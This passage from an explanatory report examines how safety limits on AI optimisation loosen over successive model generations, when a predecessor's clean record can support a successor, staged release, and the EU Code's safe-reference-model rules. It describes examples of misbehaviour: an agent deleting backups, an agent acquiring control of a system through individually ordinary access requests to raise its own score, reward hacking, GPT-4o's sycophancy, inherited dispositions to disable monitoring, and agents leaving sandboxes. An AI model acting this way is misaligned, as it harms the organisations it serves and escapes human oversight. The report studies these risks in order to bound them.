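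| Generation | Worst case, ratio cap of e² | Worst case, KL limit of 2 nats | KL divergence from model 0 in the KL worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 in a billion | 11% | 2 nats |
| 2 | 55 in a billion | 97% | 20 nats |
| 3 | 403 in a billion | 100% | 21 nats |

Model 1 is only 2 nats from model 0, and model 2 is only 2 nats from model 1, but model 2 is 20 nats from model 0. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The first 2 nats are enough to make the disaster about 100 million times more likely. The disaster is then no longer unusual under model 1, the new reference, so another 2 nats can make it almost certain under model 2. If the developer had allowed 4 nats in total, measured from model 0, the probability of disaster would have been at most 22%.

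Smaller steps only delay the problem. With a limit of 0.1 nats per generation, the worst case is 0.7% for model 1, 7% for model 2 and 63% for model 5.

The same thing happens in a milder form with ordinary drift. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the standard approximation for a small change δ in a model's parameters:

D ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. The divergence grows with the square of the change. If F stays about the same, ten equal steps of 0.01 nats in one direction end about 1 nat from the start, not 0.1. A developer who adds up the divergences between successive models would underestimate the total tenfold.

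Developers more often use a fixed penalty weight β than a fixed limit, and the effect of a chain is then easy to calculate. Model 1 multiplies model 0's probabilities by exp(r(a)/β), and model 2 multiplies model 1's by the same factor. After k generations with the same proxy,

π_k(a) = π₀(a) · exp(k · r(a)/β) / Z,

which is the solution for model 0 with a penalty weight of β/k. Five generations with an unchanged penalty are equivalent to one generation with a fifth of the penalty.

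The next table shows repeated optimization in the cloud-computing example, with a penalty weight of $1,000 for the KL-regularized policy and q = 0.2 for the quantilizer.

| Generation | Chance of deletion, KL penalty | Expected saving, KL penalty (dollars) | KL divergence from previous model | KL divergence from model 0 | Chance of deletion, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 8,440 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.5% |
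| 2 | 5.4% | 8,910 | 0.18 | 1.81 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 9,100 | 0.09 | 2.29 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 33% | 9,310 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 57% | 9,570 | 0.13 | 4.18 | 100% |

The fifth KL-regularized model raised the chance of deletion from 33% to 57%, even though it moved only 0.13 nats from the previous model. The first moved 1.17 nats, so the fifth looks far more cautious by this measure. The later generations each add at most $470 in expected savings, while the expected hidden cost climbs from about $1,500 to $57,000.

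### What would make real drift smaller

These worst cases occur only if the proxy scores the disaster highly in every generation. The cloud-computing example drifts so badly because deleting the backups scores highest and nobody corrects the proxy.

People might well correct this drift. With a 5.4% chance of deletion, model 2 would delete the backups in about one task in 18, and the company would presumably notice. If the developer then subtracted the $100,000 loss from the proxy, the exact KL-regularized solution for model 3 would almost never delete them. At least in theory, repeated optimization can therefore reverse drift towards harms, but only if people notice them.

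A pass-or-fail checker also limits the total drift. As long as the task and checker stay the same, the cap on how much more likely a passing output can become doesn't compound, because over all generations its probability is multiplied by the final pass rate divided by the original one. This protection disappears if each generation trains on a different task or checker, because the probability of a harmful habit that passes all of them can be multiplied again each time.

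A developer can also tighten the limit as the chain grows. If the penalty weight doubles every generation, the combined effect of any number of generations stays below that of a single generation with half the initial weight. In the cloud-computing example, the chance of deletion would never exceed 5.4%. Similarly, a developer using quantilizers can raise q towards 1 over the generations, so that each model departs less from its predecessor than the last one did.

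### Fixed, moving and budgeted references

The developer has three basic options. It can use model 0 as the reference for every new model, or it can use the previous model each time, as in the chains above. A compromise is to use the previous model as the reference in training but also set a total budget, measured from model 0, that no later model may exceed. The table compares these options for a disaster that model 0 causes at most once in 100 million tasks.

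| Design | Limit on the disaster after five generations | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, q = 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | Later models can't move any further from model 0 than the first one could |
| Moving reference, q = 0.1 each time | 1 in 1,000 | The limit rises tenfold with every generation |
| Moving reference with a total ratio cap of 100 | 1 in a million | The developer must keep model 0 and run it on every plan |

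The total budget should be a ratio cap. A total KL budget improves on separate KL limits, but it can still allow a rare disaster to become common, as the 22% figure shows. A developer could enforce a total ratio cap with the rejection sampling used in Conformal Policy Control. A total cap of 100, spread evenly over five generations, allows a factor of about 2.5 per generation, which corresponds to q = 0.4.

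A total cap of 100 permits the same policies as a fixed reference with a cap of 100. The moving reference only makes those policies easier to reach, because training can proceed in small, stable steps. It doesn't help with a task that model 0 can hardly do, since the total cap limits successes as well as harmful behavior. Without a total cap, a moving reference can make both far more likely than they were under model 0.

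A developer who chooses the total budget will eventually use it up. After that, a new model can still benefit from a better proxy, which directs the same amount of selection towards better plans. Moving further from model 0 would need fresh evidence about the newer models.

### Training experiments with moving references

Developers already use moving references, mostly because a fixed one holds back performance. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training ran for 10,400 steps and that the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. By the end, the reference had been replaced 25 times. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room for exploration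 against stable training.

The model's accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it answered each problem several times and its most common answer was scored. This gain reflects the whole recipe, not just the moving reference. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers. The original reference was a base model trained only to predict text, so the recipe had no trusted policy to preserve. DeepSeek's penalty weight of 0.001 was also too small to give a useful ratio cap, even within one 400-step stretch.

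DeepSeek dealt with reward hacking in other ways. It used fixed rules to reward correct answers and proper formatting, because it had found that learned reward models were vulnerable to exploitation in long training runs. The later DeepSeek-R1 did use learned reward models for general requests. But DeepSeek added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

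Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared fixed and moving references more directly. They trained a small model to summarize news articles by imitating its own best-of-n outputs. With a fixed reference and n of 4, 8 or 16, the reward soon levelled off. With n of 2 or 4 and a reference that moved every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising. At any given KL divergence from the original, the fixed and moving versions did about equally well. This fits the theory that a moving reference allows stronger selection without making it safer.

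The later version of the method replaces the reference gradually. After each training step, the new reference is a weighted average of the old reference and the current policy, with 2% of the weight on the current policy. On Gemma 7B, an open language model, this gave the same reward as replacing the reference every 50 steps, with much less divergence from the original model. The divergence still grew steadily during training. Google used this method to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

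*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) also averages the policy into its reference, with a weight of 1% per step. After 1,000 steps, the starting model's share of the average is only about 0.004%. *WARP* then merges several separately trained policies and moves the result part of the way back towards its starting point before the next round. Moving back is closer to a total budget, and Ramé and colleagues report higher rewards at a given KL divergence. But averaging a model's weights doesn't cap the probability of any particular action, so a rare disaster could still become much more common.

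*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for moving references. It studies methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, which moves probability to outputs that are not in the data. In a toy problem, updating the reference during training reduced the probability of such outputs, whereas it grew with a fixed reference. A moving reference can therefore sometimes keep a policy closer to familiar behaviour.

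They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared its answers with a baseline model's on a standard benchmark. Replacing the reference every 32 steps raised DPO's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 18.2% to 27.7%. A related method improved from 14.4% to 28.1%, and a third improved only from 14.2% to 16.5%. Results on smaller models were less consistent, and in some comparisons the version with a moving reference lost more often than it won. In separate dialogue tests, models with moving references scored better at the same KL divergence from the SFT policy and reached their best scores further from it.

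Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving away from the SFT policy is not bad in itself if it improves the measured results. That is reasonable when the reference exists to make training work, but not when it exists to limit hidden costs, which by definition the measurements leave out.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found the opposite ranking. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers repeatedly collect preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. The researchers ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges so they could compare the proxy score with a simulated true score. They tried three starting points for each round: the original SFT policy, the latest policy, and a blend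 of the latest policy with its own starting point.

Restarting from the SFT policy was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, each round began further from the SFT policy, and if an early round had exploited the reward model, later rounds couldn't repair the damage. The average true score of these policies never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The blended policies improved steadily on average, but they didn't recover from the worst cases of exploitation either. So a developer who corrects the proxy can't count on more training to undo what the policy learned from an earlier one, even though the exact solution in the cloud-computing example would undo it.

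Even with a fixed starting point, true scores rose from round to round, though the gains shrank after the third round. The improvement came from the reward model, which learned from the preferences collected in every round. This favours keeping the reference and replacing the reward model. But the experiment is small, and a larger reward model narrowed the gap between the blended policies and those that restarted. Wolf and colleagues also changed the starting weights and the reference together in the blended runs, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reference.

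In this experiment, the best method had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats from the SFT policy, and first-round policies collapsed beyond about 200. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy can become certain once the new policy has moved only 21 nats away. A KL penalty that permits distances of 50 nats or more may improve the true score, but it gives no guarantee against rare disasters, whichever policy serves as the reference.

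These studies all measure performance, not rare disasters. Gorbatovski and colleagues did score harmlessness, on 150 provocative prompts. If a model had handled them all safely, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 2% on its failure rate on such prompts. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies on 2,000 new instructions, where no failures would give a bound of 0.15%. A moving reference could raise the chance of a disaster from one in 100 million to one in 100,000 without any visible effect on tests of this size.

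### A dangerous planner made of ordinary steps

One objection to iterated quantilization is that it could produce an agent with harmful aims whose individual actions all look normal. A single light round of quantilization gives a slightly lucky version of the reference policy. After enough rounds, the search for high scores determines the plan, and the reference policy supplies only the individual actions. The storage agent that deleted a last copy through 20 ordinary choices is a simple example.

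Suppose an agent sometimes asks for access to another part of a company's computer system, and that each of ten such requests is appropriate in one task out of five. Together, the ten requests give the agent control of the whole system, which also lets it raise its own score. If the requests are independent, the reference policy makes all ten in about one task in 10 million. A chain of quantilizers that rank complete plans, with q = 0.1, could make all ten in 1% of tasks by the fifth generation and in every task by the seventh. A reviewer who checked the requests one at a time might approve them all.

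A cap on complete plans, measured against model 0, would block this route, because model 0 would rarely make all ten requests together, however normal each one is. Replacing the reference with each new model removes that protection. Once model 4 makes all ten requests fairly often, the combination counts as normal when model 5 is measured against it.

Jermyn doubted that gradual improvement would stay safe, but said in the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that it seemed better than asking for a superhuman model directly, because a model that improves continuously might never switch suddenly from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI.

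How reassuring this is depends on the kind of limit. With a ratio cap of ten per generation, a disaster can't go from one in 100 million tasks to common in a single step. If developers used each model for a million tasks, the expected number of disasters would be at most 0.1 for model 1, one for model 2 and ten for model 3. So people would have a good chance of seeing isolated cases before the disaster became frequent, provided they recognized them and a single case wasn't already a catastrophe. They couldn't count on this with a KL limit, because 2 nats per generation would be enough for the disaster to go from one in a billion tasks to one in nine between one model and the next.

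## Can a predecessor's record count as evidence for its successor?

When each model becomes the reference for the next, the limit on harm loosens with every generation because nobody learns anything new about the later models. Only evidence about those models can tighten the limit again. But a new model has no deployment record, and its developer may replace it before it builds one, so the obvious substitute is its predecessor's record.

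Engineers face the same problem when they update a driverless car or the protection software of a nuclear reactor. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this requirement may be too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still evidence, though it is weaker and it is difficult to work out by how much.

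### The two-version theorem

Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of a driverless car. Version A has driven some distance without causing a death, and the company wants to release version B. The assessor states a confidence θ that A meets its engineering goal and a confidence φ that B is no worse than A. The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with both.

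That prior contains only three possibilities:

| Possibility | A's deaths per mile | B's deaths per mile | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars meet the goal | 1.09 in 10 billion | 1.09 in 10 billion | φ + θ − 1 |
| Both cars are too dangerous | 1.09 in 100 million | 1.09 in 100 million | 1 − θ |
| Only A is safe | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1.09 in 100 million | 1 − φ |

The rate of 1.09 in 100 million is the rate for human drivers, and the company wants 95% confidence that B does no worse. The earlier example of a car moving to a second city relies on the same theorem, so the figures are the same. If θ is 90% and A has 69 million clean miles, B needs no miles of its own when φ is 100%, about 19 million when φ is 99%, and about 170 million when φ is 80%. The prior explains these figures.

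If φ is 100%, the possibility that only A is safe disappears, and A's miles count fully as B's.

If φ is 99%, the prior probabilities are 89% that both cars are safe enough, 10% that both are too dangerous, and 1% that only A is safe enough. A's clean miles more than halve the weight of the second possibility but do not reduce the weight of the third. Confidence in B reaches about 94%, just short of the target.

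If φ is 80%, the probability that only A is safe starts at 20%, and confidence in B is only about 74% before B has driven any miles.

B then needs far more miles than A did, even though the assessor thinks B is probably at least as safe. This is because A's assessment started from 90% confidence in a goal a hundred times stricter than the claim, while for B the assessor asserts only a comparison with A. An assessor who could assert the same 90% confidence about B directly would need 69 million miles without using A's record. By the formula, using A's record reduces that mileage only if φ is above about 95%.

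A longer record for A can't make up for a low φ. However many clean miles A drives, confidence in B can't exceed (φ + θ − 1)/θ before B has driven any. That limit is about 99% when φ is 99%, but only 78% when φ is 80%. To release B without further driving, the assessor needs a φ of at least 95.5%.

The same formula applies to an AI model that may cause a disaster at most once in 100 million uses, with a goal a hundred times stricter. If the old model has 75 million clean uses, the new one needs about 21 million of its own when φ is 99% and 193 million when φ is 80%.

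### Records that are too good to be true

The second-city example also showed that, beyond a certain point, more clean miles for A count against B. The table shows the size of this effect, using the formula from Zhao and colleagues, which gives 177 million miles where their graph gave about 170 million:

| Clean miles driven by A | Clean miles B needs, φ = 99% | Clean miles B needs, φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
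| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 400 million | None | 161 million |
| 10 billion | None | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

A car that exactly met the engineering goal would cause about one death in 10 billion miles. If A drives that far without causing a death, this suggests that A is better than the goal. Under the worst-case prior, A is better than the goal only if B is too dangerous.

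No car is likely to drive 100 billion clean miles soon, but chat systems reach comparable numbers quickly. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 10 billion in four days. A developer who applied the theorem to such a record could find that another week of clean use made the next model harder to approve.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace this odd result to what φ means. A claim that B is no worse than A with 80% probability allows the entire 20% chance that B is worse to lie in cases where A is excellent. They propose a stronger claim, unconditional improvement, in which B is no worse than A with probability φ whatever A's true failure rate is.

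Under this stronger claim, confidence in B rises as A's clean record grows, levelling off at φ. The earlier formula for a single car then gives the clean miles B needs, with φ in place of the prior confidence θ. B needs 69 million miles if φ is 90%, and none if φ is 95%. So even an unlimited record for A supports B only as strongly as the assessor's reasons for believing that B is no worse.

Whether the stronger claim is justified depends on how the developer made B. If B is a new system built to the same specification by better methods, only the weaker claim is justified. Past projects may show that such systems are usually safer, but this particular A could be an unusually good product of the old methods. If B is A with an independent safety monitor added, the assessor can make the stronger claim, because every failure of B should also be a failure of A, however often A fails. By analogy,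 a language model trained from scratch with a better recipe supports the weaker claim, and an old model with an extra permission check supports the stronger one.

### Moving a record to a new setting

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) presents a framework that applies similar reasoning to a change of conditions. It considers a driverless car that has operated through autumn and winter and will now operate in the same city in spring and summer. The car stays the same, but the mix of situations it meets changes.

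In their example, the claim to support is that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. Difficult scenarios, such as combinations of rain, poor visibility and heavy traffic, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.

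With these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 clean summer ones, even though summer driving should be easier. The benefit also levels off, so 10,000 winter scenarios wouldn't replace 1,200 summer ones.

The example applies to an AI developer who gives an unchanged model to new users. The developer could compare how often old and new users make risky requests, much as the researchers compare the seasons. The example doesn't cover a new model, since Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates and retraining to future work. A developer who changes the model and its users together has to account for uncertainty about the effects of both changes.

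### What could justify a high φ?

The theorem takes φ as given, and the result depends mostly on it. Salako and colleagues describe several possible grounds for φ, including fixes for known defects, an added safety monitor, and tests under conditions harsher than real use. None of these justifies certainty, because fixes sometimes introduce new faults and engineers can misjudge which conditions are harsh. They suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have made systems less safe, and they warn assessors not to pick whichever form of prior belief gives the most favourable result.

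AI models have a short history of updates. After n updates that were each no worse than the last, a developer with no other information could use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next one will also be no worse as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% takes 98 such updates, or about 16 years at one every two months. Real histories are also mixed. Among recent Claude models, some newer ones did worse than older ones on particular harms.

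A general trend towards safer models isn't enough either. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve on average while some updates make it worse. A forecast based on the trend would not reflect a bad update until failures started to appear.

Comparing the two models directly is more informative. In OpenAI's replay study, rerunning real conversations predicted the direction of sizeable changes in misbehaviour 84% of the time. That is a good result for common misbehaviour, but an assessor who used 84% as φ for a rare disaster would still need about 156 million clean miles from B in the driverless-car example.

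### A ratio cap against the old model

A ratio cap could provide a firmer basis for counting a predecessor's record as evidence for its successor. None of these reliability papers discusses ratio caps, so this argument is an inference from the papers and quantilizer theory together.

Suppose a developer builds model B so that no complete plan is more than ten times as likely under B as under model A. In the same conditions, B's disaster rate is then at most ten times A's. If A's rate is one in 10¹⁵, B's is at most one in 10¹⁴. An excellent record for A therefore can't count against B, as it can in the two-version theorem, where A might almost never fail while B is dangerous.

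Under the cap, if B fails at rate y, A must fail at a rate of at least y/10. Each clean use of A is therefore at least a tenth as good as a clean use of B for ruling out high values of y. To show with 95% confidence that B's failure rate is at most one in a million, the developer needs either three million clean uses of B or 30 million of A.

Over several generations, the exchange rates multiply. If each model has a cap of ten relative to its predecessor, a clean use counts for a tenth after one generation and a hundredth after two. Suppose every model completes 30 million clean uses before its developer replaces it. The earlier records together are then worth about 3.3 million uses to a new model, which puts the upper limit on its disaster rate at about one in 1.1 million on its first day. After its own 30 million clean uses, the limit falls to about one in 11 million. This cycle can repeat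 indefinitely without loosening these limits. Almost all the evidence for each model comes from its own record and its immediate predecessor's.

The developer also has to allow for mistakes. The deployed version of A may have included filters that the probability calculation left out, or B may have tools that A never had. Suppose the developer estimates a 1% chance that the cap fails for such a reason, independent of A's true failure rate. A's record then has to support its part of the claim with 96% confidence to keep the total doubt about B at 5%. If the chance of a mistake is 5% or more, no record for A is long enough, and B needs clean uses of its own.

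A cap of ten shows that B is at most ten times worse than A, not that it is no worse. The stronger claim holds if B is model A with a filter that replaces some outputs with a harmless refusal, because no harmful output becomes more likely and the cap for harmful outputs is therefore one. If the filter instead discards 2% of outputs and draws again, each remaining output becomes about 2% more likely, so the cap is about 1.02.

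This approach suits small updates much better than new generations of models. Small changes in probability multiply over a long plan, so enforcing a cap of ten on a new generation would discard most of what it had learned. Developers who want a large gain in ability need another basis for trusting the new model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The presumption that an update is no worse than its predecessor can fail, as it did with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll the update back three days later.

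According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed automated evaluations, safety tests and a small trial in which users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

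The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The earlier version's better behaviour had depended on a balance in its training that the update disturbed.

User approval was also a poor test of the update, because the update had trained the model to win that approval. A trial that measures approval tends to favour a model that flatters people. The small trial therefore made OpenAI more confident in the release without good reason.

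The rollback worked quickly because the harm was common and easy to notice. If the update had instead raised the rate of a disaster from one in 100 million conversations to one in a million, the increase might not have shown up in the trial or in three days of complaints. OpenAI responded by treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when its numerical tests look good, and by planning an early testing phase that users can opt into.

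### Flaws that a successor inherits

A successor can also inherit a flaw that never appeared in its predecessor's record. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to it.

In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

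A harmful disposition passed to the student in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to roughly one in ten open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

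The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud, Le and colleagues help explain this by proving that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, and generally moves it closer. The content of the outputs hardly matters, so inspecting them for signs of the trait doesn't help much.

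Successive models from one company may well share a base model, and developers already train models on other models' outputs. Suppose the old model would misbehave only if it could switch off its own monitoring, and nobody ever gave it that ability. Its record would be clean, but a successor trained on its outputs might acquire the same disposition, even if the developer filtered those outputs carefully.

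The no-worse-than claim could still be true in this case, since both models would behave equally badly if they had the chance. The danger comes from giving the successor more permissions because its predecessor did well with fewer. The experimenters planted the traits deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary training passes on hidden flaws. They are still a reason to test a successor directly for dangerous dispositions, even when its training data look harmless and its predecessor's record is good.

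### Staged release

A developer who can't justify a high φ can gradually build a record for the new model itself. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast a company can expand a fleet of driverless cars this way.

As in the aviation example, the assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults at all. After a period without accidents, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance that a further period will also be free of them. In the worst case, any faulty system fails at a rate that makes it fairly likely to survive the past period but likely to fail in the next one. The result depends only on the initial confidence and on how long the next period is relative to the past record. For 95% confidence that the next period will be accident-free, the assessor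 needs:

| Length of the next period, relative to the past record | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 7% |
| 1 times | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 100 times | 95% |

A company that starts with 92% confidence and runs a fleet of fixed size for two months without an accident can run it for ten more months. If the fleet is growing steadily, the same amount of driving takes less time, so a year without accidents supports only about another year and a half of operation.

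In one of their examples, a company runs five specialised vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. When production starts, the period it can be confident about drops to ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year of production, this period never falls below 15.4 months. The company can therefore choose a growth rate that always leaves it time to react.

The same rule would let an AI developer expand quickly at first. Starting from 1,000 clean tasks, each stage could add five times as many tasks as the model had completed so far. Seven such stages bring the total to 280 million. If the model fails once in 10,000 tasks, it has a 97% chance of failing before it reaches 36,000, and the developer can stop expanding then. Releasing it immediately for 280 million tasks would produce about 28,000 failures.

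This works only if the developer notices failures before the next stage begins. If failures can take three months to surface, as some of OpenAI's did, seven stages would take 21 months. A developer that replaces its models every few months would have to start again long before the last stage. Bishop and colleagues recognise this problem for cars that receive frequent updates. Their scheme can continue across an update if the company shows that the update doesn't reduce safety, but they leave open how to account for uncertainty about that claim.

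Few people would be 92% confident that a language model has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from confidence in a very low failure rate instead. For example, a rate of one in 100 million adds at most 1% to the risk over the first million tasks, so the calculation stays nearly the same over that period. After that, the developer needs other evidence that the rate is even lower. The scheme also has no way to recover from an accident, because a single one destroys the confidence that the system is free of faults, and the company has to stop expanding.

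### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher, argues that staged release exposes the public to the risk it is supposed to measure. In a talk summarised in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman criticises using early accident-free testing to argue that further testing is safe enough. The criticism also covers phased releases of software updates and arguments that a system is probably perfect, which is where Bishop and colleagues start. The outline of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), says that testing a car's safety on public roads without a driver is unsafe, and concludes that bootstrapping doesn't fix this.

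Companies often reply that their cars will save lives in the long run. In a presentation to San Francisco's county transportation authority, Koopman (2023) rejects this as a justification for taking chances now and recommends a policy of doing no harm during deployment. Koopman also notes that five million miles of testing isn't enough to show that a car saves lives, which takes more than 100 million miles.

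The defenders of staged release reply that some risk is unavoidable. In *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023), they consider a system whose safety argument puts its chance of an accident at no more than one in a million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, the risk on the first mission could be almost 10%. Regulators who approve such a system usually act as if the argument were certain to be right. Starting small allows for the doubt and exposes fewer people to the risk. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the same worst-case reasoning puts the risk on the next mission at no more than about one in 25,000.

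They also recommend a backup argument for a weaker claim that deserves more confidence. If engineers could be sure that the chance of an accident was at most one in 1,000 even if the main argument was wrong, the risk on the first mission would be at most about one in 10,000.

The table of initial confidence supports an important part of Koopman's case. To be 95% confident about a period ten times as long as the record, an assessor must already be 93% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, so the clean record adds only two percentage points. With 7% initial confidence, 100 clean tasks justify only four more tasks. Staged release therefore can't replace a good safety argument made before anyone outside the company faces the risk.

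Koopman's alternative is to base expansion on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe, rather than on distance driven. An earlier proposal, *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), would base the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. For an AI agent, this might mean that a developer widens access only after its monitor has caught deliberately planted failures and its engineers have explained every near miss, not just after a month without complaints.

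Expansion also brings situations that a small trial never included. Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* describes a Waymo robotaxi that couldn't handle a road closure caused by a grass fire, so a police officer had to get in and move it. Such failures across a fleet of a million could overwhelm the police. A widely released AI agent could cause similar problems if many copies responded to the same unusual event in the same way.

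Developers of AI agents can partly answer Koopman's objection by choosing who bears the early risk. They can run the first stages in a sandbox, then on reversible tasks for customers who have agreed to take part. This protects other people only as long as the agent can't reach them, and agents have already got out of test environments and affected strangers. Staged release is most useful for harms that a developer can detect quickly and survive once, because stopping after the first failure is too late if that failure is a catastrophe.

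## How do regulators and developers use earlier products as safety references?

Regulators and AI developers sometimes decide how much to trust a new product by comparing it with an earlier one. Their rules show how people grant trust by comparison, extend it from one product to the next, and withdraw it. But the rules compare whole products and do not constrain an optimizer, so they don't limit how much more likely a new model can be to take a harmful action than the earlier one.

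### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a rule of this kind for AI. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models with fines.

The rule is in Appendix 2 of the Code's chapter on the most advanced models, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer has less to do for a new model if it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. To be a safe reference model for a given risk, a model has to meet three conditions:

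1. It was on the market before the chapter came out. Alternatively, the developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable, and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Developers automatically meet this condition for their own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

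A new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think the risk has grown.

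The developer also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

None of these conditions depends on how long the reference model has been deployed. A model can become a reference as soon as its assessment is complete and the AI Office has its report. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of Claude model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra to do for them. Here the most capable model is the reference for weaker ones, whereas in mild optimization the reference is usually weaker than the new policy, which is supposed to achieve more.

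Models that were on the market before the chapter came out can become references without the full assessment. In an accompanying statement, the experts who led the drafting name OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the rules cover. All three were already available, so each developer could use its own as a reference unless it had reason to think the model's risks were unacceptable. The AI Act also gives models of that age until August 2027 to comply. But this exception helps little with the most capable models of 2026, because a new model that clearly outscores its reference doesn't qualify.

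### What the developer gains

A similarly safe or safer model is exempt from several requirements, mostly ones that involve outsiders:

| Requirement | Ordinary rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Required, unless the developer can't find qualified ones | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
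| Scheduled updates to the Model Report | Every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Developer's own evaluations | Required | Required |
| Model Report to the AI Office | Required | Required, with a justification of the comparison |

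A developer uses the Model Report to explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Because the exemptions remove most outside testing, the AI Office has to judge the comparison largely on the developer's evidence.

If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference for the model that relied on it. If it doesn't find one, it must meet all the ordinary requirements for that model, including any parts of the risk assessment it had skipped. The model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime, but other rules may require a faster response. A serious incident or near miss can be grounds for updating the Model Reports of similar models. The Code's definition of a similar model includes the reference and the models compared with it.

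### Can an exempted model become a reference?

The Code has no explicit rule on whether a model that relied on these exemptions can itself become a reference, and there are two plausible readings.

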